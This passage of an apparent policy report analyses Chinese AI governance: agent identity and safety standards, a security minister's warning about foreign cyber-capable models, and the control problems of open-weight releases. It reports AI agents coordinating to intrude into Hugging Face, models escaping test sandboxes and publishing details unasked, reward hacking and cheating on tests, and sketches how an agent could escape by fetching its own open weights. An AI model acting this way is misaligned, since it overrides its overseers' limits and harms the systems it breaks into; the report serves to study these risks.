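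马爱平 reports that a government electronics institute led the drafting, with Huawei, Tsinghua University, Inspur and other organisations. According to SESEC, Zhu Meina of the standards administration said the series addresses agents' inability to work together, weak identity management and traceability, and the high cost of innovation. There is no international agreement on how to identify agents, so China has a chance to shape one.

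An identity code helps agents that behave honestly. When a hospital's agent contacts an insurer's agent, the insurer can use the code to check whom it is dealing with and keep a record. An agent that breaks into the insurer's system will not present its code. The insurer could refuse every agent without a valid code, but an intruder would probably get in through a route that doesn't require one.

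### The planned mandatory standard

The mandatory standard on agent safety could have much greater force. Officials opened the project in July, and China had begun drafting by mid-September, The Standard reports. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. The drafters still have to publish a text for comment, then get it through expert review and official approval. Chinese rules normally allow up to 24 months from the start of such a project to the final draft, which would therefore be due by mid-2028. Companies would then usually get a transition period.

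The published scope still specifies little more than the subject, which is agent safety in general. This appears broader than the standards for particular fields that the three bodies supported in May. The law allows mandatory standards only for a few purposes, mainly to protect health, life, property, national security and the environment, or to meet basic needs of economic and social management. Preventing agents from attacking computer systems easily fits these purposes.

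It is unclear whether the standard will apply to agents that a company never sells. The Standardization Law bans producing, selling, importing or providing products and services that fail a mandatory standard. A strict regulator could say that a laboratory "produces" an agent as soon as it builds one, but a company would reply that an experiment is not yet a product. The drafters could resolve this by stating whether the standard covers internal use.

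Phone makers face a check sooner, under the industry ministry's November notice on network access. People's Daily Online's *手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) compares this check to needing a licence before starting a job, and gives the example of preinstalled agents that answer messages, order food and book flights. *划界立规引导AI健康发展* (2026), a CNFOL commentary, notes that the ministry is regulating the AI inside the device as well as the hardware, and says the ultimate aim is to keep technology under human control.

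In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and the research institute CAICT, launched a self-discipline convention on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). It covers trust between agents and the infrastructure that connects them. The signatories include some of the companies best placed to test the identity standard in practice, but the convention depends on their willingness to follow it.

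### Wang Lihong's warning

According to The Standard, the CAC's Wang Lihong expressed concern on 1 September 2026 about frontier models that leave test sandboxes and attack production systems, the live computer systems that people depend on. This danger is more serious than a phone assistant that exceeds its permissions.

In May the CAC's official had talked mainly about products already in use. Wang was talking about a danger that can arise during testing, before a model is released. The July intrusion into Hugging Face is the most likely reason for the change.

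Wang's statement created no duty for developers, but Chinese companies have reason to think it applies to them. In August, researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a test sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Standard. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a cybersecurity exercise. They had contacted one another, although their environments were meant to keep them apart, and Sina stresses that no human told them to do any of this. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

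The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to the company's technical report. Liu Dian of Fudan University told Sina that Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack while it was happening.

If a Chinese company had run the same exercise in Beijing and its agents had broken into a Chinese platform, the documents would have applied as follows.

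| Document | Who should act | Binding? | Covers internal testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 policy on agents | Ministries, and developers through them | No | Yes, as a principle for research and development |
| Framework 3.0 with Appendix 2 | Developers, deployers and users | No | Yes, as advice |
| GB/Z 185-2026 | Anyone who connects agents | No | Only if the developer adopts it |
| Notice on agents in devices | Manufacturers and app stores | Yes, through the network licence | No |
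| 2023 measures on generative AI | Providers of public services | Yes | No |
| Ethics review measures | Organisations that research or develop AI | Yes, mainly through their own committees | Yes, if the project falls within their scope |
| Cybersecurity Law | Network operators; the ban on intrusion covers everyone | Yes | Only through the networks involved |
| Planned mandatory standard | Producers, sellers and providers | Not yet | Open |

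The trial measures on AI ethics review, which the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued on 20 March 2026, come closest to a compulsory check before release. Reviewers consider whether a system is controllable and trustworthy, among other things, according to the Mondaq article on approval. Rules in force since December 2023 also require outside experts to re-examine research on highly autonomous decision systems intended for settings with safety or health risks.

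An exercise with hundreds of agents that can attack computers arguably belongs in that category. The company might answer that a sealed test is not a setting with safety risks, and before July many reviewers would probably have agreed. A review also takes place before the work starts, so it could make the company improve its isolation and monitoring but could not stop an agent during the exercise.

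The Cybersecurity Law forbids anyone from illegally intruding into another's network, so the Chinese company could not defend itself simply by saying that no law specifically covers agents. But the criminal offence of intrusion requires intent, and none of the company's staff would have intended the attack. Regulators would have a stronger case arguing that the company had failed to secure its own network, since the agents moved through parts of it that they had no permission to enter. It is unclear how a Chinese court would treat this argument. The platform could also sue for compensation and cite the Supreme People's Court's guidance on preventive measures.

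The duty to report the incident would still fall mainly on the platform. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics without authorization and opened files that were not public. OpenAI told the Australian authorities only on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox, according to Sina. Under China's incident-reporting measures, a portal operator that had not noticed the intrusion would have had nothing to report, and the developer could probably have kept silent.

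Some measures in Appendix 2 would have helped more than others. Approval steps would probably have achieved little, because the agents did not ask for approval and no team could have checked tens of thousands of messages in three days. Least privilege would also have failed if the company had relied on the same isolation that failed at OpenAI. Separate identities and protected logs would have been more useful, perhaps allowing the company to recognise its own agents within hours of the platform's first public notice instead of several days later.

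These rules would not help much if an American company's agents attacked a Chinese platform. Chinese authorities could order the platform to protect itself, but they could not easily make the developer stop its agents or hand over its logs. They would probably have to use the incident channel that the Chinese and American governments announced in September.

Zeng Yi told Sina that good guardrails and solid outside supervision would prevent the great majority of such incidents. He does not think companies can manage this alone, because they do not fully know the newest risks either. He wants neutral bodies that sit between business and government to monitor them. Such a body would be most useful in the months before release.

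## State security warnings about foreign frontier models

If American AI agents broke into a Chinese platform, the MSS would want to know who had sent them. Minister Chen Yixin's article of 13 September 2026 is the ministry's fullest public account of AI attacks from abroad. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that the article ran in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the regulator CAC, and that the journal posted it on WeChat.

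Chen argues for developing AI quickly before he discusses its dangers. He opens with eight points from Xi's statements on AI. In Cowhig's translation, AI is a "strategic technology", innovation is the primary driving force and security is the baseline. Chen writes that China should rely on itself, mobilise resources nationwide and aim for a "systemic leap" in its AI capabilities. Caixin's summary links the article to the national security reforms in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030.

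### The six risks

Chen puts political security first. In the 金融界 extract, he writes that Chinese AI products had more than 500 million users by June 2026 and processed over 140 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. He warns that "hostile forces" use faked audio and video, generated text and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He calls this opinion warfare and cognitive warfare, and considers it a direct threat to China's political system and ideology.

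The user figures do little to support this. A foreign propaganda campaign would reach people through social media even if they had never used a chatbot, and the people behind it would hardly need a Chinese product to write it. The complaint also predates the current boom in agents. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative already opposed using a technological lead in AI to manipulate opinion and interfere in other countries' affairs.

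Chen names the two American models in his next warning, which is about cyberattacks. On espionage, he writes that foreign intelligence agencies use automated web crawlers, data mining and profiling to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. He also blames Chinese users who enter sensitive information into foreign AI products, and claims that this has caused large-scale leaks, though he gives no figures.

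He has some reason to worry about those users. The American company Anthropic's Claude models are officially unavailable in China, but ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that Chinese programmers are fans of the company's coding tool, Claude Code. A programmer who uses such a tool on an employer's software sends at least part of that software abroad. Chen also warns that outsiders could remotely take over the permissions that tools like "lobster" hold on a user's device. "Lobster" is the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became hugely popular in the first half of 2026.

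Chen's fourth risk is technological monopoly. He writes that "relevant countries" use trade blacklists, technology controls, industry standards and closed-source ecosystems to hold others back in the name of national security. Lianhe Zaobao takes this as criticism of the United States, which Chen does not name. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, connects it with Xi's objection in July to stretching the concept of national security. That objection sits awkwardly with Chen's own broad use of the concept, since his list treats public opinion, data, industrial supply chains, social trust and warfare as matters of national security.

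The fifth risk, to social governance, is the only one that does not involve an adversary. Opaque algorithms and poisoned training data may amplify prejudice, and companies may lose their users' trust if personal data is misused. It may also be hard to establish who is responsible for automated decisions. Chen's complaint about lagging law belongs here.

He ends with warfare, citing the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as evidence that AI is moving from a supporting role to a key one in intelligence, targeting and command decisions. He says the side with the most precise algorithms for perception, judgment and strikes will hold the initiative. This is as much a reason to build military AI as to fear it, and he does not call here for human control over weapons.

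### Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and decided not to release it to the general public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing it gave a limited version to organisations such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation for defensive work, and none of the 11 that ChinaTalk lists is Chinese. A month later OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant of its GPT-5.5 model, to vetted security teams as a limited preview, according to gmt8press' *AI giants compete fiercely!*

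Chen discusses both under the heading of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber attack and defence. He writes that they mark a stage at which AI is greatly improving people's ability to find software vulnerabilities, write malware and turn both into weapons, and that cybersecurity is entering a phase of automated, "AI versus AI" attack and defence. Some countries and organisations, he says, can now find flaws in bulk, link them into a route of attack and complete complex hacking tasks, which creates serious risks for China's critical information infrastructure.

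Chen presents the models as a sign of what other people can now do, so the threat he describes comes from whoever uses them. A headline that calls the models themselves the threat simplifies this slightly. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Chen also gave no example of an attack.

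There is good evidence that Mythos has this capability. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. NSFOCUS's *Security Plan for AI Threats* (2026) reports that Mythos was the first model to complete it. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. NSFOCUS sells security products and benefits from customers' worry, but the test was the institute's.

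Chen's description of models completing complex hacking tasks is therefore accurate for at least one of them, under test conditions. Failing seven times in ten would not deter an attacker who could start again. But a real power company is harder to attack than a simulation, because staff may notice an intruder and cut off access.

Anthropic said in April that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other software, according to HotNews.ro's *China anunță că are un model AI la fel de puternic*, which draws on Reuters. One of them had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used media library. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by late June, GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5, a later version of Mythos, on key benchmarks.

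Axios is more sceptical about how much these models add. Researchers can already find many of the same bugs without them, and the security company Aisle, which also has a product to sell, claims that its own AI system beats Mythos in several tests. If Aisle is even partly right, Chen would still have reason to worry, because the dangerous capability would already have spread beyond two models that their makers restrict.

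Evidence of harm is much thinner. Martin writes that reports of vulnerabilities have reached record levels since June, but that nobody has yet seen a matching rise in cyberattacks. Defenders may be finding and fixing the flaws first, attackers may be holding back what they have found, or victims may not have noticed the attacks. The evidence so far supports Chen on what the models can do, but how much damage will follow is still unclear.

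Chinese scientists had reached a similar view of the capability months earlier, without blaming a foreign country. In April, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers in London. In a joint statement, summarised in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they warned that groups with little technical skill and no state backing might within a year acquire some of a state's attack capabilities. Chen makes the same point about falling barriers, but the scientists called it a common threat and asked countries to work on it together.

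### What Chen leaves out

The word *shikong* (loss of control) does not appear in Chen's account of the six risks or in any press summary of his remedies. One of the points he takes from Xi may echo the line about human control, but Chen did not list loss of control as a risk himself. Press reports also include no warning from him about human extinction and no request that Chinese companies slow down. He did not address the American companies' calls for a slower pace, published the day before.

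He could have used the term, which was in official use and politically safe. In July, a Xinhua commentary on Xi's Shanghai speech discussed preventing AI from going out of control and turning against human well-being. He probably left the term out because the MSS's job is to look for spies and subversion. Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig* makes the same division, noting that the scenario of AI escaping human control comes from the CAC, not the security service.

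| Chen's risk | Who does the harm in his account | Closest he comes to AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces | Automated accounts that spread rumours |
| Cyberattack | Some countries and organisations | Fully automated attack and defence |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign intelligence agencies; careless Chinese users | Agent tools that outsiders can take over |
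| Technological monopoly | "Relevant countries" | Nothing |
| Social governance | Nobody in particular | Automatic decisions for which nobody answers |
| Warfare | Armed forces | AI's larger part in targeting and decisions |

In nearly every row, the AI does what the person or state using it wants. An automated attack does not need a human at each step, but it is under control as long as it stays on the target its owner chose. Chen does not consider what happens if it attacks a different target.

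Mythos is a good example of the danger Chen omits. ChinaTalk reports that the model escaped a restricted sandbox and leaked information to the open internet. Anthropic's testers had asked it to try to escape, so getting out showed skill, but nobody had asked it to publish details of how it did so. TC260's drafters would recognise the unrequested publication as behaviour that departs from expectations. Chen saw the model as a tool for China's enemies. A model this good at breaking into networks justifies fears of both hostile use and loss of control.

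Since July 2023, China's Counter-Espionage Law has treated a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as espionage if a spy organisation or its agents carried it out or directed it, or if others colluded with them. An AI agent that had escaped from a test would not be working for a spy organisation, so its intrusion would not fit that definition, but investigators would first have to work out where it came from. Even with its own logs, OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack to identify its agents as the likely attackers. Chinese investigators who found similar traffic in a power company's network would not have the developer's logs, and their minister has told them to expect a hostile state, so they might well mistake an accident for an attack.

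### The remedies

Chen proposes seven remedies, which the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News lists in his order. The first is that the party must lead AI governance, as it already controls the internet and data, and turn the advantages of its leadership into results. He then asks ministries to work together and to make AI *anquan* part of security work in other important fields.

The third remedy is better warning, which includes the supervision platform and regular risk guides. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Chen also wants the authorities to study where AI is heading and close loopholes promptly. The fourth remedy, innovation, covers basic theory, AI chips, development frameworks and application software. It also covers national and regional pools of data and the "East Data, West Computing" network, which moves computing work to data centres in western provinces. The remaining remedies are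 better law, public campaigns and international cooperation. On cooperation, Martin reports that Chen calls AI an "international public good" which should help poorer countries catch up.

The third remedy would help most against the cyberattacks he describes. A monitoring platform could pass a warning about a new vulnerability from one power company to all the others. It might also detect an escaped agent, since it would look for intrusions whatever their cause. No summary of the remedies mentions an emergency stop, a test for deceptive behaviour or a limit on what agents may do. If the innovation programme worked, it would produce more capable Chinese models, which would make TC260's safeguards more necessary.

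### Earlier warnings from the ministry

On 16 November 2023 the ministry published an article on how to resolve the national security challenges that AI brings. The Financial Times's description of Chen's article as the ministry's first public statement on AI is therefore wrong if taken literally. Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarises the earlier article, which named data theft, cyberattack, economic security and military security among the risks. Chen's list has a close counterpart to each. The earlier article also proposed a national security "barrier", the image that Chen used in his title nearly three years later.

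In August 2025 the ministry also issued a narrower warning, on its WeChat account, about "data poisoning", in which false material in training data corrupts a model's answers. It cited research in which a training set with 0.01 percent false text increased a model's harmful output by 11.2 percent. Chen also briefly mentions poisoned data under social governance.

The minister's article is still a change because he signed it himself, named two foreign products, and put political security first. Political security does not appear in Akin Gump's summary of the 2023 article. The Financial Times may have meant that no state security minister had set out a position on AI at this length before, which is more plausible.

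Other journalists also overstated the article's standing. World Journal calls it Beijing's highest-level and most detailed statement on AI's security risks. But Xi, who outranks Chen, had spoken about those risks in July, and Framework 3.0 covers the technology in far more detail. Bloomberg's description, "one of Beijing's most detailed warnings", is safer. I know of no official text that covers foreign threats more fully.

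### Export controls as an "inherent" risk

TC260 shares Chen's complaint about foreign export controls. Clause 2.1.4(c) of Framework 3.0 lists them among the inherent risks of AI, the class that also contains models that deceive their evaluators. The first edition, from 2024, said that certain countries might use "unilateral coercive measures", such as technology barriers and export restrictions, to disrupt the global AI supply chain and cut off chips, software and tools.

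The classification is odd, because an export ban is a foreign government's decision, not a flaw in the technology. TC260 could reply that dependence on a single foreign supplier is a weakness in the system itself. For example, a hospital has a safety problem if its AI runs on chips it cannot replace and software that no longer receives security updates.

The remedy for that problem is a second supplier, which does nothing about a model that alters its shutdown script. Because the framework puts both dangers in one class, a ministry that pays for a domestic chip factory can present the spending as work on the inherent risks of AI. But more and better chips would also let Chinese companies train more powerful models sooner, and TC260 expects those models to have the most trouble with deception and disobedience. A chip shortage might delay both the models and the trouble. Grouping the two dangers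 makes it easy to miss that reducing one could bring the other sooner.

The proportions are different, though. Export controls take up one clause of Framework 3.0, while foreign pressure runs through most of Chen's list.

### A real threat and a case for party control

Chen's worry about Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber is reasonable, and any foreign government would have good reason to share it, whatever its politics. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June that frontier models could change cyber operations within months. That same month the American government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of a less powerful version of Mythos than the one that worries Chen.

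China also lacks access to the defensive benefits. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese company 360 Security Technology, calls this "one-way transparency". Americans could use such models to search Chinese systems for weaknesses, while Chinese companies have no comparable tool to search their own. The complaint is fair but somewhat exaggerated. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw that Mythos found, Chinese users of that software can install the fix too, although this doesn't help with software that only Chinese organisations use.

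Zhou's solution was to build what he called a Chinese version of Mythos. On 24 June he presented this tool, Tulongfeng, which searches for vulnerabilities automatically, along with a second tool for defence. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou compared Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. According to Reuters, he said that AI of this kind could protect critical infrastructure and also provide an advantage in attack. Zhou was selling a product, and the claim that it matches Mythos is his own. His argument is still revealing because he uses fear of a foreign weapon as a reason for China to own one too.

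Chen's article supports a similar argument for self-reliance, and also one for party control. He lists political security first among the risks and party leadership first among the remedies, although the evidence for the cyberattack risk is stronger than for anything he writes about propaganda. He does not discuss China's own offensive cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies. Martin mentions leaked documents that appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on infrastructure in neighbouring countries. He also cites an Anthropic report, published days before Chen's article, about a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for vulnerabilities. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and Anthropic says two of its operators were undergraduates in Hunan.

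Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the New York Times that Beijing approaches AI safety as an adversary rather than as a partner in a common human task. He read the article as a red line drawn before Xi's September meeting with Donald Trump, and as a message that China will not trade data sovereignty or political security for an international agreement. He is right about the tone, but international cooperation is one of Chen's seven remedies, and the two governments announced their channel for AI incidents less than two weeks later, so the red line evidently allowed some agreements.

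I think Chen named the two models because of their capabilities, and wrote most of the rest out of concern for party control and self-reliance. If he had cared only about cyberattacks, he would have put them first and written more about fixing software.

Chinese companies will probably soon have models of this kind. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu promised one before the end of 2026, while the American think tank IAPS expects it in February 2027. In the same discussion, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that the party may come to see AI-enabled cyberattacks as a threat on the same level as forbidden content, and that the existing system of tests and registration would let the party respond quite smoothly.

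If so, Chen's warning about American models could become a reason to restrict Chinese ones. Officials imposing such restrictions would have to decide whether a developer may publish such a model for anyone to download, which Chen does not address in his six risks.

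## Open-weight models and control after release

A company that publishes its model's weights cannot take them back, because other people may already have copies, which run without the company's servers or permission. Human control then depends on whoever runs each copy.

China has a large stake in this problem. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai (Zhipu) publish the weights of some of their best models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models' weights private.

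### What the developer gives up

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can screen requests with a separate program, ban a user or replace a faulty version overnight. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that releasing the weights permanently ends these options. Users can leave out the screening program. Training a model to refuse harmful requests has a more lasting effect because it changes the weights themselves, but AISI warns that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily by training the model further on examples in which it complies.

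| Task | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a fault | The developer changes the version on its servers | The developer publishes a new version; old copies keep the fault |
| Exclude an abuser | The developer closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Stop the model | The developer ends the service | Every operator has to stop its own copy |
| Study a fault from outside | Researchers need access from the developer | Anyone with enough computing power can do it |

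Some control remains after release because the largest open models need servers that few people own. Many users therefore rent servers from cloud companies, which can watch for abuse. An organisation that runs the model in its own data centre avoids this monitoring.

Open weights would also make escape easier for an AI agent. An agent built on an open model could download its own parameters from a public website, while one built on a closed model would have to steal them before it could run elsewhere, and an engineer might notice such a large file leaving the network. This scenario is hypothetical, and an agent with open weights would still need computers to run on.

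### The Chinese case for openness

Chinese developers argue that cybersecurity teams can inspect an open model, adapt it and use it for defence, The Standard reports. Their best example comes from the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. The platform's security staff had more than ten thousand log entries to analyse, and the commercial models they tried first repeatedly hindered the work. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) attributes this to the guardrails on American frontier models. The staff then installed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished the analysis within hours, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV.

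The guardrails probably failed because a record of an attack contains the intruder's commands and malicious code, and a filter that checks only the text may not distinguish a victim's request from an attacker's. Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 without asking another company to make an exception.

Yuyuan Tantian uses this case to argue more broadly that open models can "heal themselves", because research institutes, businesses and independent developers can all find faults and write protections without waiting for one company's update. It says Chinese open models have been downloaded more than ten billion times in total, and argues that wide use exposes more weaknesses. It also accuses Western critics of using safety as a pretext for export controls and bans. It quotes one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who compared releasing large open models to selling nuclear weapons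 in shops.

AISI, which has no interest in promoting Chinese companies, accepts much of the case for openness. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits open models with increasing transparency, letting many people test them for weaknesses, and reducing market concentration. Private hosting also keeps sensitive data away from the model's developer, which matters to a victim whose logs may contain passwords. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

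Another benefit is that no provider can change or withdraw a model that people already run themselves. This appeals to any government that fears a foreign supplier might cut it off, a fear reflected in Chen Yixin's complaint about closed foreign ecosystems. But it also means that no one can recall a dangerous model.

The "self-healing" argument is weaker. Ordinary open-source software improves when strangers find and repair bugs, because users want the repaired version. But a criminal who wants a model to write malicious code has no reason to install a version that refuses. Even honest users may keep an old copy for years because their own product depends on it.

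Inspection also has limits, because engineers cannot tell what a model will do by reading the billions of numbers that make up its weights. TC260 acknowledges this in another clause of Framework 3.0, which describes the reasoning of deep-learning systems as opaque and their errors as hard to trace and correct quickly.

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that badly judged safeguards can hinder defenders. It is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights, since a closed developer could give vetted security teams a less restricted version of its model, as OpenAI has done with GPT-5.5-Cyber. But a team that has not been vetted before an attack may not have time to apply during one.

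### What the frameworks concede

The Chinese government has generally supported open models. Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0, from 2025, the government's first authoritative discussion of the risks from open weights. In it, TC260 warned that faults in a base model can spread to every product that other companies build on it, and that criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models" of their own.

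The first risk matters for loss of control because some unwanted behaviour comes from ordinary training. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes how models learn "reward hacking", getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. It cites a June 2026 paper by Alibaba's Qwen team, which concluded that no patch can remove this tendency because it follows from training a model for long enough towards an imperfect goal. If so, thousands of companies that adapt an open model may inherit its reward hacking, and many will not know how to test for it.

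In clause 2.1.1(b) of Framework 3.0, TC260 criticizes both closed and open models. Closed models are hard to audit, their developers design the safeguards alone, and users cannot adjust them. These safeguards are also poor at distinguishing between situations, which matches Hugging Face's experience. With open models, people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and nobody can update or repair every copy.

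TC260 gives roughly equal space to the defects of closed and open-weight models, but those of open-weight models are more serious for control. A closed developer can quickly make its rules more flexible or let auditors in if a regulator insists, but no regulator can order the repair of a model on computers it doesn't know about.

### Remedies before and after release

Framework 2.0's remedy for open models was stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from base models. Sheehan and Singer rightly find this unsatisfying. Assessment might warn companies about a flaw, but each company would still have to fix its own copy, and criminals who wanted the flaw would leave it in place.

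In the same framework, TC260 also proposed that developers exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data. Although TC260 proposed this measure for weapons risks in general, it could do more, because users can remove a model's refusals more easily than they can supply expert knowledge it never learned. It would not make the model more obedient, and it would work poorly against cyberattacks, because a model that understands software well enough to repair it can usually also find ways to break it.

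According to CCTV News, Framework 3.0 strengthens the security of the open-source ecosystem and specifies what people may not do when downloading and using open models. A Chinese bank that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator will probably comply. But the prohibitions carry no penalty of their own, and a criminal or a foreign intelligence service would have less reason than a bank to follow them.

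China's binding rules mostly apply after someone has turned a model into a product. A company that offers a public chatbot in China has to pass the security assessment even if it downloaded the underlying model for free. A developer that only uploads the model's weights may not be providing a "service" under the 2023 measures. TC260's risk-grading scheme has a similar gap, because companies grade an application by its purpose and scale, which a developer publishing weights doesn't know.

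The best opportunity for control therefore comes before release. Yuyuan Tantian's article defends openness but accepts this to a surprising degree. It cites an AI policy specialist who would let developers open basic capabilities freely and some frontier capabilities only partly, with access controls and safety tests for high-risk ones. Developers would assess dangerous capabilities before releasing a model, and there would be arrangements afterwards for reporting serious incidents and governing modified versions. The article adds that China's support for openness does not mean spreading every capability unconditionally.

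Western researchers have made similar proposals. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends testing and controlling specific high-risk capabilities instead of whole models. It attributes gaps in European rules to the "loss of control inherent in open distribution", meaning that the developer loses control of the file, regardless of how the model behaves. *Beyond the binary*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, also rejects a simple choice between open and closed models.

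These proposals would solve the problem only if someone had the power to block a model's publication. Yuyuan Tantian's article shows that the idea is acceptable in state media, but it is only a non-binding commentary. None of the three frameworks can currently stop a Chinese company from publishing a model.

### How far open models lag on cyber tasks

If open models lag behind closed ones, defenders have time to prepare before dangerous abilities become freely available. In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months for two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

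The institute used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking weak encryption, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that Mythos completed in the spring, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks but did considerably worse on the long attack.

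Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but complied when the testers asked again a few times. The open models were also cheaper. A full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, and so may accept the weaker model.

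AISI cautions that its simulated networks had no active defenders, which raises every model's results. But its testers also did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, which may understate their abilities. AISI adds that its estimate cannot be used to predict how soon open models will match the large advance that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If a Chinese model of the Mythos class arrives in February 2027, as IAPS forecasts, the lag will be about ten months rather than seven.

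The lag matters for Chinese security too. Chen warned about two American models whose makers restrict access, but anyone who wants to attack a Chinese power company can download GLM-5.2. Z.ai would have no way of knowing if a foreign intelligence agency or a teenager in Hunan used it this way.

### The Kimi K3 finding

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hosted model and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

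Kimi K3 performed better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. In the simulated attack it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 known browser vulnerabilities, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading models did so on 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. To measure the American models fully, the testers had to switch off safeguards that ordinary users cannot remove.

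Moonshot published the weights anyway. In early August Frontier Security, an American research company, reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test sandbox. The model gained access to information outside the test, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. Unlike American models in earlier incidents, it did not try to break into other companies' systems, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that the lack of guardrails made Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model".

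Frontier ran the test alone, using sandbox software that AISI gives away free, although some reports give the impression that the model escaped from AISI itself. AISI told Bloomberg that the software had no inherent vulnerability, that the problem came from how Frontier had configured it, and that the company had offered no evidence for its claims.

If AISI is right, Kimi K3 used a gap the testers had left in the environment, which takes less skill than breaking out of a secure one. This could still count as misbehaviour, because TC260's Framework 3.0 explicitly includes models that exploit configuration errors to get past isolation. But without the test's instructions and logs, outsiders cannot tell whether Kimi K3 ignored a limit or used access it had been given, so for now the incident is weak evidence of loss of control.

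It also isn't evidence that open models, or Chinese ones, misbehave more than others. According to Axios, AISI said in July that every model it had tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. Open models differ from closed ones in what the developer can do after discovering misbehavior. When OpenAI found that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it could contain them and pause training. Moonshot can improve the next version of Kimi, but it cannot correct the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

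Moonshot did not respond to questions from Bloomberg or Reuters. Chinese regulators do not appear to have commented publicly on Kimi K3. Less than four weeks later, Wang Lihong of the CAC warned about models that bypass sandboxes, but she did not mention Moonshot in the remarks reported by The Standard.

This silence matters because operators can fix only the faults they know about. Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, writes that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests. China's incident-reporting measures do not require public disclosure, and the United States has no comprehensive federal rule requiring it either. Colville adds that Z.ai used to keep a public list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then removed it and said future findings would appear in state databases. A hospital in Brazil running its own copy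 of a Chinese model might therefore never hear about a fault that the developer and the CAC both knew about, even though only the hospital could switch that copy off.

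## China's diplomacy on loss of control

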